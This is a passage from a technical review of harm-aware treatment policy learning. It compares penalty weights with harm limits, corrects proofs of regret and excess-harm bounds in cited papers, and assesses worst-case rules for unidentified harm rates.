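If treatment has no cost, this is the usual rule with β = u_l/u_g − 1. Weighing harm and benefit equally gives β = 0.

Wu and colleagues also relate these weights to their rule through β = u_l/(u_g − u_l), but this formula applies only when benefit weighs more than harm, and it does not follow from their objective. When the weights are equal, there should be no penalty, but the formula divides by zero. It also excludes anyone who weighs harm more heavily than benefit, which is the case a harm penalty is for. This error does not affect their theorem or the idea behind the conversion. Given the correct β, the implied harm limit is the harm rate of the best policy at that β.

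In the three-group example, someone who counts a harm as 1.5 times as important as a benefit has β = 0.5. The best policy then treats groups A and B, so the implied limit is 0.083. Someone who counts a harm as three times as important has β = 2 and an implied limit of 0.017. Wu and colleagues recommend trying several pairs of weights and checking the limits they imply. This also helps avoid a limit so low that nobody gets treated or so high that it has no effect.

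The conversion is also useful in the other direction. Suppose a board picks a limit of 0.01 because 1% sounds cautious. The best policy then treats 60% of group A and leaves the rest untreated, even though the treatment helps ten people in A for each one it harms. If the board would not defend withholding treatment at those odds, it should raise its limit.

Under a harm limit, each person's treatment also depends on the make-up of the population. Suppose half of all newcomers belong to another group, D, whom the treatment never helps, and the rest divide equally between A, B and C. The policy leaves D on the reference action, so treating all of A and B now harms only 4.2% of the population. A limit of 0.05 therefore lets the policy treat a fifth of C as well. The patients in B and C are the same as before, but the penalty weight implied by the limit has fallen from 1 to 0.2.

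Wu and colleagues recalculate β for each new set of patients, so two identical patients who arrive in different months could easily get different treatments because of who else arrived with them. With a fixed penalty weight, they would get the same treatment.

### Limits on a sequence of decisions

For sequences, Li and colleagues propose maximising the discounted total outcome subject to a limit on the discounted total of the harm rates. They state that the best policy at a given β also solves this constrained problem if the limit equals that policy's total harm. The three-line proof above shows that they are right.

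In their own proof, they instead argue, incorrectly, that the best policy under a limit always causes exactly as much harm as the limit allows. They reason that if a policy causes less harm than that, some patients must still be going without a treatment that would improve the total outcome, but there may be no such patients. The three groups above are a counterexample when the discount factor is zero, which reduces the problem to a single decision. With a limit of 0.2, the best policy treats all three groups, and its harm rate is only 0.167. The claim also conflicts with Wu and colleagues' theorem, which allows for limits that make no difference.

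Another problem with the proof is that it sorts patients' histories by whether the total outcome is positive, when what matters is whether the total is higher than under the alternative. Adding 10 to every outcome could make every total positive without changing which policy is best.

A penalty weight can always be converted to an equivalent harm limit, but converting a limit to a weight requires randomised policies. If patients follow one policy with probability q and another with probability 1 − q, the average outcome and the harm are weighted averages of those for the two policies. The achievable combinations therefore form a convex region when plotted with harm on the horizontal axis and outcome on the vertical axis. At any point on the region's upper edge, a straight line can touch the region without crossing it, and the slope of that line is the penalty weight β. So for every harm limit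 above zero, there is a β for which the best policy under the limit is also one of the best penalised policies.

In the earlier example with four patients, the second round of surgery raises the total outcome from 29 to 30 and the harm rate from 1/4 to 1/2. The second round harms two patients and adds one unit of outcome, so the two policies score equally when the penalty is 0.5 per patient harmed. If the harm limit is 3/8, the best mix of these two policies is to toss a coin for each patient at the second step, which gives an expected total of 29.5. Li and colleagues' algorithm always picks one action for each state, so it cannot produce that policy for any value of β.

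Their limit also needs converting to a rate before use, because it applies to a discounted total. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that harms 5% of patients at every step, indefinitely, has a discounted total of 0.5. Multiplying that total by 0.1 (one minus the discount factor) recovers the 5%. Discounting also gives later harm less weight, so a policy can harm more patients and still meet the limit if it harms them later. Discounting later benefits may be reasonable, but a decision-maker who wouldn't tell patients that harm next year counts for less should set a separate limit on undiscounted harm.

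### Choosing from a range of penalty weights

Few people can name the right β or λ without seeing what each would lead to. A practical approach is to compute the best policy for many values of β and choose among the results:

1. Start from β = 0 and increase it until the policy gives nearly everyone the reference action. For single decisions, the only values that matter are the break-even weights, which the analyst can calculate for every record and sort. For sequences, the analyst has to run the learning algorithm again for each value.
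2. Estimate the average outcome and the harm rate of each policy, using records that played no part in learning it.
3. Plot outcome against harm, and add more values of β wherever the harm rate jumps.
4. Look for stretches where a small loss of outcome prevents a lot of harm, and for stretches where a further loss prevents hardly any.
5. Repeat the exercise for several values of the outcome correlation.

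The plot also provides a check on the learning algorithm. Suppose one policy is best at β₁ and another is best at a higher price, β₂. Writing down that each policy is the best at its own price, and adding the two inequalities, gives

(β₂ − β₁)(H₂ − H₁) ≤ 0,

so harm cannot rise as the penalty increases. If the plotted harm does rise, then either the estimates are noisy or the algorithm has failed to find the best policy for some values of β.

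In Li and colleagues' simulations, raising β from 0.5 to 0.9 was clearly not worthwhile, because it cut the discounted outcome from 1.712 to 0.981 and left average harm at 0.043. They penalised the harm rate but reported the size of the losses, so the extra penalty might still have prevented some small harms. An analyst should plot whichever of these two measures the penalty targets, and preferably both.

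Counts are easier to discuss than rates. For 10,000 newcomers in the three-group example, extending treatment to each group in turn has these consequences:

| Extension | Additional people helped | Additional people harmed | Helped per person harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat A | 1,667 | 167 | 10 |
| Also treat B | 1,333 | 667 | 2 |
| Also treat C | 1,000 | 833 | 1.2 |

The last column is 1 plus the break-even β. People can say whether helping 1,000 more people justifies harming 833 others without knowing what a penalty weight is.

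The people who would bear the harm are best placed to answer. Someone in group B has a 40% chance of gaining from the treatment and a 20% chance of losing. They may be more willing to accept those odds than a hospital worried about lawsuits, or they may be less willing. For a single decision, β can differ between people, because the rule compares the average effect with the harm penalty separately for each person. A doctor could show patients the odds and let them apply their own weight. A limit on harm across the whole population doesn't allow this, because one patient's willingness to take a risk uses up part of the harm allowed for everyone else.

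### What a penalty weight is worth

When the penalty applies to the harm rate, the meaning of β depends on the scale of the outcomes, as the rescaling example showed. A weight of 2 means two lives per person harmed if the outcome is survival, but two points per person harmed if the outcome is a test score.

One remedy is to compare β with a familiar quantity on the same scale. In Li and colleagues' HIV analysis, the policy learned without a penalty had an average outcome of 6.063. Their lowest weight, 3, subtracts about half of that average for each certain harm, and their highest, 7, subtracts more than the full average. It would also be useful to compare β with the difference in average outcome between treatment and no treatment.

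When the penalty is on the harm value, its weight β does not depend on the outcome's units, because the harm value is measured in the same units. The score of an action is then its expected gain minus (1 + β) times its expected loss, so β = 1 means that each point lost counts as much as two points gained, whether the points are test marks or blood pressure. The reverse is true of limits, since a ceiling on the harm rate has no units, while a ceiling on the harm value changes with the outcome's scale.

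### Who bears the harm under a population limit

A limit on the population's harm rate does not restrict how the harm is distributed among people. Scauda and colleagues discuss Mueller and Pearl's example, in which a drug raises recovery from 21% to 49% in both sexes but harms 21% of men and no women. They argue that if not everyone can have the drug, women should uncontroversially get it first.

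Suppose that half the population are men and the limit is 0.05. The best policy treats every woman and about 48% of the men, chosen at random, and gives the other men no drug. Everyone harmed is a man, and the harm rate among men is 10%, which the overall rate of 5% does not show.

The decision-maker could instead set a limit of 5% for each sex, with a separate β for each. The policy would then treat only 24% of the men. The harm rate among men would fall to 5%, but their chance of recovery would also fall, from 34% under the population limit to 28%. If all the men had the drug, 49% would recover. A limit meant to protect a group can therefore worsen the group's average outcome by withholding a treatment that helps more of its members than it harms.

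A fixed penalty weight treats all the men alike. Their break-even weight is 0.28 / 0.21, or about 1.33, so the policy gives every man the drug if β is lower than that and gives it to none of them if β is higher. When the policy treats men, the harm still falls entirely on them, but no man is denied the drug because harm to other men has used up the harm limit.

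## Bounding the loss and the excess harm of the learned policy

Each penalty weight has a best policy, but an analyst can only approximate it from a finite set of records. A policy's score is its outcome minus the penalty, and the learned policy's regret is the best possible score minus its own. Its excess harm is the harm it causes minus the harm the best penalised policy causes. Li and colleagues prove bounds on both for sequences of decisions, and Wu and colleagues prove a bound on the regret for single decisions.

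### The regret theorem

Let J(π) be the expected discounted total of outcome minus penalty under a policy π. Let π* be the policy with the highest J, and let π̂ be the policy that results from K rounds of fitted Q-iteration on n transitions. According to the theorem of Li and colleagues,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 4ε√d / [λ₀(1 − γ)²] + 2CdMκ log(n) / [λ₀(1 − γ)³√n] + 2γ^K(M + β) / (1 − γ)²

with probability at least 1 − n^(−κ) − d·exp(−nλ₀/8). Here ε is the largest error in the estimated harm rate over all states and actions, d is the number of features in the linear model of the Q-function, and M is the largest absolute value that an outcome can take. The coverage constant λ₀, which is unrelated to the harm limit λ, is small when the records say little about some combination of features. C is an unspecified constant, and a larger κ gives more confidence in exchange for a larger second term.

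The first term comes from errors in the harm estimate. It does not contain n, so more records reduce it only by making the harm estimate more accurate. The second term comes from noise in the regressions, and quadrupling the number of transitions roughly halves it.

The third term is the remainder from stopping after K rounds. Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the penalty weight is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so no policy's regret can exceed 20. The third term is then about 2.1 after 50 rounds and 0.01 after 100.

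The printed algorithm divides the transitions between the rounds, so adding rounds leaves fewer transitions for each one, but the proof assumes that every round uses all n. To match the algorithm, the second term should use the size of one batch instead of n. In the earlier example, with 400 transitions per round instead of 20,000, this makes the term about four times larger.

All three terms grow quickly as γ rises and later outcomes gain weight. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the largest possible total by 10, the first term by 100 and the second by 1,000.

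### How the proof works

The proof follows an error from a single regression through to the final policy:

1. In any round, compare the regression on the adjusted outcomes with the one that the analyst would run if they knew the true harm rates. The targets differ slightly, and least squares can magnify the difference when the data cover the features poorly. The fitted values differ by at most 2ε√d/λ₀.
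2. Even with the true harm rates, the regression would miss the average targets, because outcomes and next states are partly random. A lemma from Hu and colleagues limits this error for every function that the model can represent. It therefore applies in each round, although the targets depend on earlier fits.
3. Adding these two errors gives the error of one round. Each round passes on at most a fraction γ of the error it inherits, so the total is at most the one-round error multiplied by 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), plus whatever remains of the error in the starting guess.
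4. Suppose no estimated value is now off by more than e. The action with the highest estimated value can then be at most 2e worse than the best action. Over all later steps, such losses add up to at most 2e/(1 − γ).

Steps 3 and 4 each contribute one factor of 1/(1 − γ). The second term has a third factor because the values the regression must fit can be as large as M/(1 − γ).

### The missing penalty weight

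The first step contains a slip. The adjusted outcome is Y − β · ĤR, so an error of ε in the harm rate changes it by βε. The proof uses ε alone. With the correction, the first term becomes

4βε√d / [λ₀(1 − γ)²].

The second term needs a similar correction. It contains only M, but adjusted outcomes can be as large as M + β in absolute value, as stated in the proof.

The printed first term is ten times too large at a penalty weight β of 0.1, the lowest in Li and colleagues' simulations, and seven times too small at 7, the highest in their HIV analysis. At a weight of 7, an error of 0.05 in the estimated harm rate changes the adjusted outcome by 0.35, or nearly 6% of the average outcome of the policy learned without a penalty. An analyst who doubles β has to halve the error in the harm estimate to keep the first term unchanged.

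A heavy penalty still limits excess harm, as a simple identity shows. Because the score is outcome minus β times harm,

regret = outcome shortfall + β × excess harm.

The learned policy can therefore cause a lot of excess harm only if its regret is large or its outcome is much better than that of π*. The learned policy cannot do better than the policy with the best average outcome. In the earlier example with groups A, B and C, the best policy at β = 2 treats only A and gains 0.150, while the largest possible gain is 0.233. The excess harm is then at most (regret + 0.083) / 2.

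Dividing by β also cancels the β in the corrected first term, so an error in the harm estimate adds no more to this limit on excess harm at a high penalty weight than at a low one. The error can still worsen the outcome more at a high weight, because a policy that wrongly avoids treatment can give up a large benefit to prevent harm that would not have happened.

### Where the assumptions fail

Li and colleagues describe their assumptions as mild and standard. Most are standard in reinforcement learning theory, but several are hard to meet with medical records.

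**Linearity and closure.** The theorem relies on a linear Q-function and on a closure condition called Bellman completeness, which, as explained earlier, a harm penalty makes harder to meet. Hu and colleagues cite results showing that when closure fails, the number of records needed can grow exponentially with the number of features or the length of the horizon, even if the true Q-function is linear and the data cover every feature.

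Closure always holds if there are finitely many states and the model has a separate indicator for each combination of state and action. Such a model can represent any function, so closure still holds when a penalty is added. However, the analyst learns about each combination only from its own records.

The coverage condition requires the smallest eigenvalue of E[φφᵀ] to be at least λ₀, where φ is the vector of features of a recorded state and action, so the features must vary in every direction. Hu and colleagues show that when each combination of state and action has its own indicator, λ₀ is the frequency of the rarest combination in the records. If the rarest combination occurred in one of every 1,000 visits to a doctor, λ₀ is 0.001, and the first two terms are 100 times larger than at 0.1.

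A small λ₀ also lowers the probability with which the theorem guarantees the bound. With 20,000 transitions, ten features and λ₀ = 0.001, d·exp(−nλ₀/8) is 0.82, so that probability is less than 18%. Coverage can also fail when every action is common. If two features nearly duplicate each other, the data cannot separate their effects, and λ₀ is close to zero. The analyst can then drop one of the two features.

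Hu and colleagues prove their lemma for independent transitions, but Li and colleagues pool successive visits by the same patients, which tend to be alike. If 1,000 patients each made 20 identical visits, the 20,000 transitions would contain no more information than 1,000 of them. The theorem also requires bounded outcomes, while the Gaussian formula for the harm rate is based on a normal distribution, which is unbounded. This conflict matters little if extreme outcomes are rare.

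**Uniform accuracy of the harm estimate.** The theorem depends on the largest error over all states and actions, so a good average is not enough. Suppose the analyst knows only that the harm rate is a smooth function of p features, with smoothness s, which is roughly the number of derivatives it has. The best possible method then has a largest error that shrinks in proportion to

(log N / N)^(s/(2s + p)).

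With ten features, smoothness 2 and 10,000 records, this is about 0.37 before constants, and halving it would take about two million records. For comparison, guessing a harm rate of 0.5 for everyone, without using the data, gives an error of at most 0.5.

A correct parametric model does much better, because its error usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Fitting linear regressions for the means and variances may therefore give an accurate harm estimate from a few thousand patients. But if the true relationships are curved, part of the error will remain however many patients there are.

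Li and colleagues' own linear simulation violates this assumption because its harm rate jumps from 0 to 1. Any continuous estimate must be wrong by at least 0.5 near the jump, and an estimate that jumps slightly in the wrong place is wrong by 1 between its jump and the true one. More data cannot remove this error, and the theorem depends on the largest error, however few patients it affects. In practice, few patients may be close enough to the jump for it to matter.

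### A rate, not a forecast

Even when every assumption holds, the bound is far too loose to predict the regret in a particular study. Suppose there are five states and two actions, and all ten combinations are equally common, so that d = 10 and λ₀ = 0.1. Suppose also that the estimated harm rate is off by at most 0.01, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. The bound's corrected first term is then about 126, but the regret cannot exceed 20 when outcomes lie between 0 and 1.

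A direct argument gives a much tighter bound here. The error in the harm rate changes any policy's discounted total by at most βε/(1 − γ) = 0.1. The policy that looks best is therefore at most 0.2 worse than the true best, as long as the regressions add no further error.

The lemma behind the second term is just as pessimistic. For the same ten combinations, the explicit constants in Hu and colleagues' theorem imply that the error scale for the Q-function would fall to 1 only after more than 20 trillion transitions. In their simulation, however, regret falls steadily with only a few hundred. The theorem is useful for comparing how the errors shrink, but a hospital could not use it to decide whether a policy is ready for patients.

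### From low regret to low harm

A policy can have almost no regret and still cause much more harm than the best penalised policy. In the three-group example, treating group B has an average effect of 0.20 and a harm rate of 0.20. At β = 1.01, the best policy leaves B untreated because the penalty for harm slightly exceeds the average effect. A learned policy that treats B by mistake has a regret of 0.0007, but its harm rate is 0.083, compared with 0.017 for the best policy.

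To rule out such cases, Li and colleagues add a margin condition, which limits how often the best and second-best actions are nearly tied. Let Δ(x) be the difference between their Q-values in state x. The condition is that, for every t > 0,

Pr(0 < Δ(X) < t) ≤ C_Δ t^α,

where C_Δ and α are positive constants. If both are 1, at most 10% of states have a gap below 0.1. If α is 3, at most 0.1% do. A larger α therefore means fewer close decisions.

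Let R be the regret bound from the first theorem. The harm theorem then gives

|excess harm| ≤ [2/(1 − γ)] · (C_Δ + 1) · [(1 − γ)R]^(α/(α + 1)).

Here harm is the discounted total of the harm rates, which is at most 1/(1 − γ). A corollary bounds the difference in the discounted outcome by M times the same expression.

The proof first limits P, the discounted share of decisions on which the learned policy departs from the best one. Pick a threshold t. Decisions with a gap below t make up at most C_Δ t^α of the total. Each of the other mistakes costs at least t, so their share cannot exceed (1 − γ)R/t without breaking the regret bound. Choosing t to bring the two parts into balance gives

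P ≤ (C_Δ + 1) · [(1 − γ)R]^(α/(α + 1)).

The last step converts mistaken decisions into harm.

With γ = 0.9, C_Δ = 1 and (1 − γ)R = 0.01, the bound on excess harm is 4 for α = 1 and about 1.3 for α = 3, out of a maximum of 10. A bound of 4 means the learned policy's harm rate, averaged over steps with discount weights, could be up to 40 percentage points higher than the best penalised policy's.

The constant C_Δ can also be large. In the three-group example at β = 1.01, a third of the population has a gap of only 0.002, so with α = 1 the condition holds only if C_Δ is at least 167. The theorem's limit is then far above 1, which is the largest possible harm rate in a single decision.

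### Which patients must have clear choices?

Li and colleagues do not specify the distribution of states in their margin condition. At the end of their proof, they apply the condition to the discounted distribution of states that the learned policy visits. That distribution is unknown until the policy is learned, and it can differ from the one in the records.

The margin condition could hold in an archive but fail under a new policy. Suppose close decisions are rare in the archive because doctors usually gave a drug that kept patients stable. A new policy that stopped giving the drug might send many patients into states where the next choice is nearly a tie.

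Hu and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by requiring the condition to hold for every policy that the model could produce. They mention that a common assumption about overlap helps to justify this. If no policy visits any state more than, say, 30 times as often as it appears in the records, then a margin condition that holds in the records also holds under every policy, with a constant at most 30 times larger. An analyst can look for close decisions in the records, but would have to assume the factor of 30, because it concerns patients who may not be in them.

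Exact ties cause a different problem. The condition covers only gaps above zero, so it places no limit on how many patients have two equally good actions. These ties don't affect regret, because either action is optimal, but they can affect harm. At β = 1 exactly, treating group B and leaving it untreated have the same score, so both policies have zero regret, but their harm rates are 0.083 and 0.017. With zero regret, the harm theorem would imply that the two rates are equal. The proof fails at the step where it counts only mistakes with a gap strictly between 0 and t, instead of all mistakes with a gap of at most t.

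### A missing factor in the harm theorem

The conversion from mistakes to harm also leaves out a factor of 1/(1 − γ). A wrong decision can affect harm at every later step, because it can put the patient in a different state. Its effect on total harm can therefore be as large as 1/(1 − γ). Adding up the mistakes over time brings in another 1/(1 − γ), so the limit should be

|excess harm| ≤ P/(1 − γ)².

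The printed version has 2P/(1 − γ). Both factors appear in successive lines of the proof of the outcome corollary, but only one remains in the result.

A simple case shows why both are necessary. Suppose the learned policy makes one mistake, at the first step. The mistake puts patients in a state where even the best policy harms half of them at every later step, while the right choice would have led to a state where nobody is harmed. With γ = 0.9, the first step has a tenth of the total weight, so P = 0.1, and the printed conversion gives an upper bound of 2 units of excess harm. The actual excess harm is 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 units.

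Restoring the factor raises the bound in the numerical example from 4 to 20 when α = 1, and from about 1.3 to 6.3 when α = 3. Total harm can never exceed 10, so the bound of 20 is uninformative.

### Why the loss shrinks faster for single decisions

Wu and colleagues obtain a stronger result for single decisions with binary outcomes. Let a be the largest error in the estimated average effect and r the largest error in the estimated harm rate. They show that the regret shrinks at least as fast as the largest of a², r² and 1/N, where N is the number of people in the records.

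The squares arise because errors matter only when decisions are close. The best policy treats a person if the score τ(x) − β · HR(x) is above zero. If the estimated score is off by at most e, the learned policy can make the wrong choice only for people whose true score is within e of zero. Each of those people loses at most e. If the scores are spread out with a density of at most δ, no more than 2δe of the population is that close to zero, so the total loss is at most

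2δe × e = 2δe².

With a density of 1 and an error of 0.1, at most 20% of people get the wrong decision, and the average loss over the population is at most 0.02. Halving the error reduces the limit on the average loss to 0.005. The 1/N term presumably arises because the analyst also has to estimate β from the records to meet the harm limit.

The squaring helps most when estimation is slow. With ten features and smoothness 2, and ignoring the logarithm, halving the error in the harm rate takes about 128 times as many records, while halving the regret takes about 11 times as many.

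A bounded density is a margin condition with exponent 1, but it is stricter about ties than the version for sequences. It applies to everyone whose score is within t of zero, including those at exactly zero, so it rules out any group of tied patients. Both this condition and the smoothness assumption behind their choice of β fail when the records only sort people into a few categories.

The limit on excess harm shrinks more slowly than the limit on regret. The same argument limits the share of wrong decisions to 2δe, and each one can change a person's risk of harm by up to 1. Excess harm is therefore at most 2δe, without the square that appears in the limit on regret. In the example, the limit on excess harm is 0.2 when the limit on regret is 0.02. Wu and colleagues' theorem concerns only the regret at the ideal penalty weight, so it does not bound how far the learned policy might exceed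 the decision-maker's harm limit λ.

### Fast rates for sequences

Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for sequences without a harm penalty. If the error in the Q-function shrinks in proportion to a_n and the margin condition holds with exponent α, the regret shrinks in proportion to a_n^(1 + α). In linear models that satisfy closure and coverage, a_n is proportional to 1/√n, so the regret is proportional to 1/n when α = 1.

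They expect an exponent of about 1 in most problems with continuous states. They prove this for Q-functions that are linear in features of the state, if no policy concentrates patients too heavily in any small region of those features. With finitely many states, positive gaps cannot be arbitrarily small, and the regret shrinks exponentially.

A simulation tested the new theory on a problem with two continuous state variables, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. It ran fitted Q-iteration on 64 to 512 transitions, 70 times at each size. On a log-log plot, regret fell with a slope of −0.96, with a 75% confidence interval of ±0.08. The new theory predicts −1, and the older theory predicts −0.5. This is good evidence for the faster rate, although it comes from a single artificial problem that satisfies the linear assumptions exactly.

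The fast rate applies when the problem stays fixed as the data grow. For any given amount of data, some problems have gaps so small that the learner cannot yet distinguish the actions, so the fast rate is not yet visible.

Li and colleagues say that the log(n)/√n rate in their regret theorem agrees with Hu and colleagues. It matches Hu and colleagues' rate for the error in the Q-function, but Hu and colleagues' rate for regret is faster. Li and colleagues get a slower rate because they assume in step 4 of the regret proof that every decision might be a close one. They use the margin condition only afterwards, to turn the regret bound into a harm bound.

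Applying the condition directly to the Q-function gives a better result. If every estimated value is within e of the truth, the learned policy can be wrong only where the gap is at most 2e. In the regret theorem, R equals 2e/(1 − γ), so 2e is the same as (1 − γ)R. Leaving exact ties aside, the share of mistaken decisions is therefore

P ≤ C_Δ · [(1 − γ)R]^α.

The exponent is now α instead of α/(α + 1). For the earlier numerical example, the different limits on excess harm are as follows, with 10 as the largest possible value:

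| Margin exponent α | Printed theorem | Missing factor restored | Direct argument, factor restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 0.0001 |

Under the same assumptions, the direct argument tightens the bound by more than the missing factor loosened it. But all the figures assume a regret bound of 0.1, which the theorem's constants make unachievable with realistic amounts of data. The exponent in the last column is also credible only if the margin condition is, and an analyst cannot confirm from the logged data that close decisions will be rare under the new policy.

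### How harmful is the policy used for comparison?

Low excess harm means the learned policy is about as harmful as the best penalised policy, which may itself harm many people. In Mueller and Pearl's example, a learned policy that gives the drug to every man has no excess harm at any penalty weight below about 1.33, yet it harms 21% of the men. Jin and Egami address the separate problem of limiting the harm rate itself in a finite sample.

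The theorems also require the estimated harm rate to approach the true one as records accumulate. That happens only if the analyst has assumed the right relationship between the potential outcomes.

In the earlier example with mean outcomes of 1.0 and 0.8, an analyst who sets β to 0.8 and assumes a correlation of 0.9 gives the treatment. If the true correlation is zero, the harm rate is 0.389, and the average effect of 0.2 is less than the true penalty of 0.311. The regret is 0.111 per patient in a single decision, and the excess harm is 0.389, because the best penalised policy would have treated nobody. Collecting more records would make the estimated means and variances more precise but would not change either figure.

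## Keeping the harm rate under a limit when it cannot be identified

An analyst who doesn't want to assume a correlation between the potential outcomes can instead use the highest harm rate consistent with the records. The resulting policy stays within its limit whatever the true correlation is, but it gives up more benefit than necessary if the true harm rate is lower.

### Assuming the worst for every group

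The most cautious rule that Wu and colleagues propose, the pessimistic strategy, replaces the harm rate with its upper limit, min(μ0, 1 − μ1), where μ0 and μ1 are the success rates under the reference action and the treatment. With success rates of 0.5 and 0.7, this limit is 0.30, while the harm rate would be 0.15 if the two potential outcomes were independent. The average effect is 0.2 in both cases, so the pessimistic rule drops the treatment once β passes about 0.67 (0.2 / 0.30), compared with about 1.33 (0.2 / 0.15) under independence.

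The rule reduces to a comparison of success rates. If μ0 + μ1 is less than 1, the treatment must multiply the success rate by more than 1 + β. If the sum is greater than 1, the treatment must divide the failure rate by more than 1 + β. In the example, treatment cuts the failure rate from 0.5 to 0.3, a factor of 1.67, so the switching point for β is again 0.67. Critics who object to basing decisions on unobservable harm could still apply this rule, because it uses only averages.

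The cost is easiest to see under a harm limit. Suppose everyone in a population has success rates of 0.5 and 0.7, and the limit λ is 0.05. The policy can then treat only a randomly chosen share of people, which depends on what the analyst is willing to assume:

| Assumption about the outcome correlation (ρ) | Highest possible harm rate | Treatment dropped when β exceeds | Share treated when λ = 0.05 | Average gain |
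|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.67 | 17% | 0.033 |
| At least −0.2 | 0.196 | 1.02 | 26% | 0.051 |
| At least 0 | 0.15 | 1.33 | 33% | 0.067 |
| At least 0.1 | 0.127 | 1.57 | 39% | 0.079 |

If the potential outcomes are in fact independent, the policy in the first row harms 2.5% of the population, which is half of what the limit permits. It gives up half of the gain that the limit would have allowed.

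### Relying on an expert's lower bound

The other rows of the table follow a less cautious rule by Wu and colleagues. An expert names the lowest plausible correlation, and the analyst uses the harm rate at that value, which is the highest plausible harm rate because the rate falls as the correlation rises. If the expert's figure is lower than the success rates permit, the rule is the same as the pessimistic one.

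A doctor may be willing to say that the correlation is not negative but unable to give a number. Setting its lower bound to zero halves the worst-case harm rate in the example. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion*, also maximise the outcome while keeping an upper bound on the harm rate within a limit. They prove that, as records accumulate, their estimate of the bound approaches the true bound and the learned policy's outcome approaches the best possible. According to Jin and Egami, the method assumes a correlation of zero or more, so it offers no protection if the correlation is negative.

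Scauda and colleagues prefer to ask experts for an odds ratio. This is the odds of success with treatment among people who would succeed without it, divided by the same odds among people who would fail without it. A ratio of 1 means the outcomes with and without treatment are independent, and a higher ratio means they tend to go together. Any odds ratio is possible in every group, which is not true of a correlation.

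Wu and colleagues compared their rules in simulations with 1,000 records, each repeated 1,000 times. The policy with the best average outcome harmed about 15% of people and had a success rate of 0.56. With a limit of 0.05, the cautious rules lowered the harm rate to about 5% and the success rate to about 0.52. The rule that assumed a correlation of at least 0.1 slightly exceeded the limit when the true correlation was zero. When the correlation was positive, it stayed within the limit and had the best outcome of the cautious rules. None of the simulations had a negative correlation, so they showed how much the pessimistic rule lowers the success rate but not how it performs when people would need it.

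### Capping the worst case

Wu and colleagues suggest a compromise for analysts who find the pessimistic rule too strict. They cap each person's worst-case harm rate at the value that only a share α of people exceed. With α = 0.10, the cap is the 90th percentile. They say that a policy that meets the limit λ on these capped rates has a true harm rate below λ with probability at least 1 − α.

That does not follow. For at least 90% of people the capped rate is still a valid upper limit on their own harm rate, but the harm rate of a policy is an average over everyone it treats, including the other 10%. Those are the people at highest risk, and they are the only ones whose limit the cap lowers. A small example shows the result:

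| | 90% of the population | 10% of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate without treatment | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Success rate with treatment | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Average effect | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Worst-case harm rate | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Capped harm rate | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Suppose λ is 0.02. The capped rates allow the policy to treat everyone, but the true harm rate can be 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.063, more than three times the limit. If the outcomes pair up in the worst way, the policy exceeds the limit every time rather than one time in ten. The cap also raises the break-even penalty weight for the high-risk group from 0.22 to 5, which makes the group look like a good candidate for treatment.

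A weaker guarantee does hold, that the true harm rate is below λ + α/2, which is 10% when λ = 0.05 and α = 0.10. The policy treats only groups in which treatment raises the success rate, and the worst-case harm rate in such groups is always below 0.5. The cap therefore understates the harm by less than 0.5, for at most a share α of the population. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, the capped rule kept harm near or below the limit, but the correlations were zero or positive, so the true harm rates were well below the worst case.

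### Which policy should the worst case be compared with?

The pessimistic rule depends only on how badly a treatment might turn out. Ben-Michael and colleagues also account for the possibility that withholding it is a mistake. Their separate weights on benefit and harm, described earlier, amount to a penalty weight β when treatment has no cost. Because the harm rate is unknown, they choose the policy that minimises the largest possible loss relative to some alternative policy.

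Suppose β is 1 and the success rates are again 0.5 and 0.7. The harm rate can be anything from 0 to 0.30, so the penalised advantage of treatment can be anything from 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 to 0.2. The decision depends on the alternative:

- Compared with treating nobody, treatment might lose 0.1, so the policy withholds it. This is the pessimistic rule.
- Compared with treating everyone, withholding might lose 0.2, so the policy treats. With this comparison, it treats every group with a positive average effect.
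- Compared with the best choice that someone who knew the harm rate would make, treating might lose 0.1 and withholding might lose 0.2. The policy treats, because that has the smaller possible regret.

For a group with a positive average effect, the minimax regret policy treats if the average effect exceeds half of β times the worst-case harm rate. In the example, it stops treating only when β exceeds 1.33. This is also the switching point under independence, but only because μ0 is 0.5. The policy is a reasonable compromise for someone who is worried about both kinds of mistake, but it does not keep harm under a limit. Up to 30% of the people treated in the example could be harmed.

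To learn such a policy from data, an analyst must first classify people, for example by whether treatment raises their success rate and whether their success rates with and without treatment add up to more than 1. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that the regret of the learned policy is bounded by the regret of these classifiers, so accurate classifiers give a policy with small regret. In the heart catheter data, the method's recommendations changed substantially with the weights on harm and benefit and with the choice of alternative policy. Policies that limited the maximum share of patients whom the catheter might kill had a higher maximum share of patients who might have been saved by a catheter they were not given.

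### Ranking groups by their worst case

When Scauda and colleagues rank groups by average gain per unit of harm, as described earlier, they measure harm by its worst case. For a binary outcome, the priority score is

(μ1 − μ0) / min(μ0, 1 − μ1).

Assuming the worst-case harm rate can change who gets priority. In the full version of the earlier example, people in two groups are already on various treatments, and the policy may switch them to the best treatment for their group.

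| Current situation | Success rate before and after switching | Average effect | Score under independence | Score in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, treatment 0 | 15%, 65% | 0.50 | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| Group 1, treatment 2 | 20%, 65% | 0.45 | 6.4 | 2.3 |
| Group 2, treatment 0 | 55%, 95% | 0.40 | 14.5 | 8.0 |
| Group 2, treatment 1 | 65%, 95% | 0.30 | 9.2 | 6.0 |

Group 2 ranks last by average effect, third under independence, and second in the worst case. At most 5% of its patients can be harmed, because only 5% fail on the best treatment.

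Suppose each row makes up a sixth of the population, and the policy may harm at most one person in 60. Under the worst-case ranking, the policy can switch everyone in group 2, for an average gain of 0.117. If it started with the largest average effect instead, it would reach the limit after switching two-thirds of the first row, for an average gain of 0.056.

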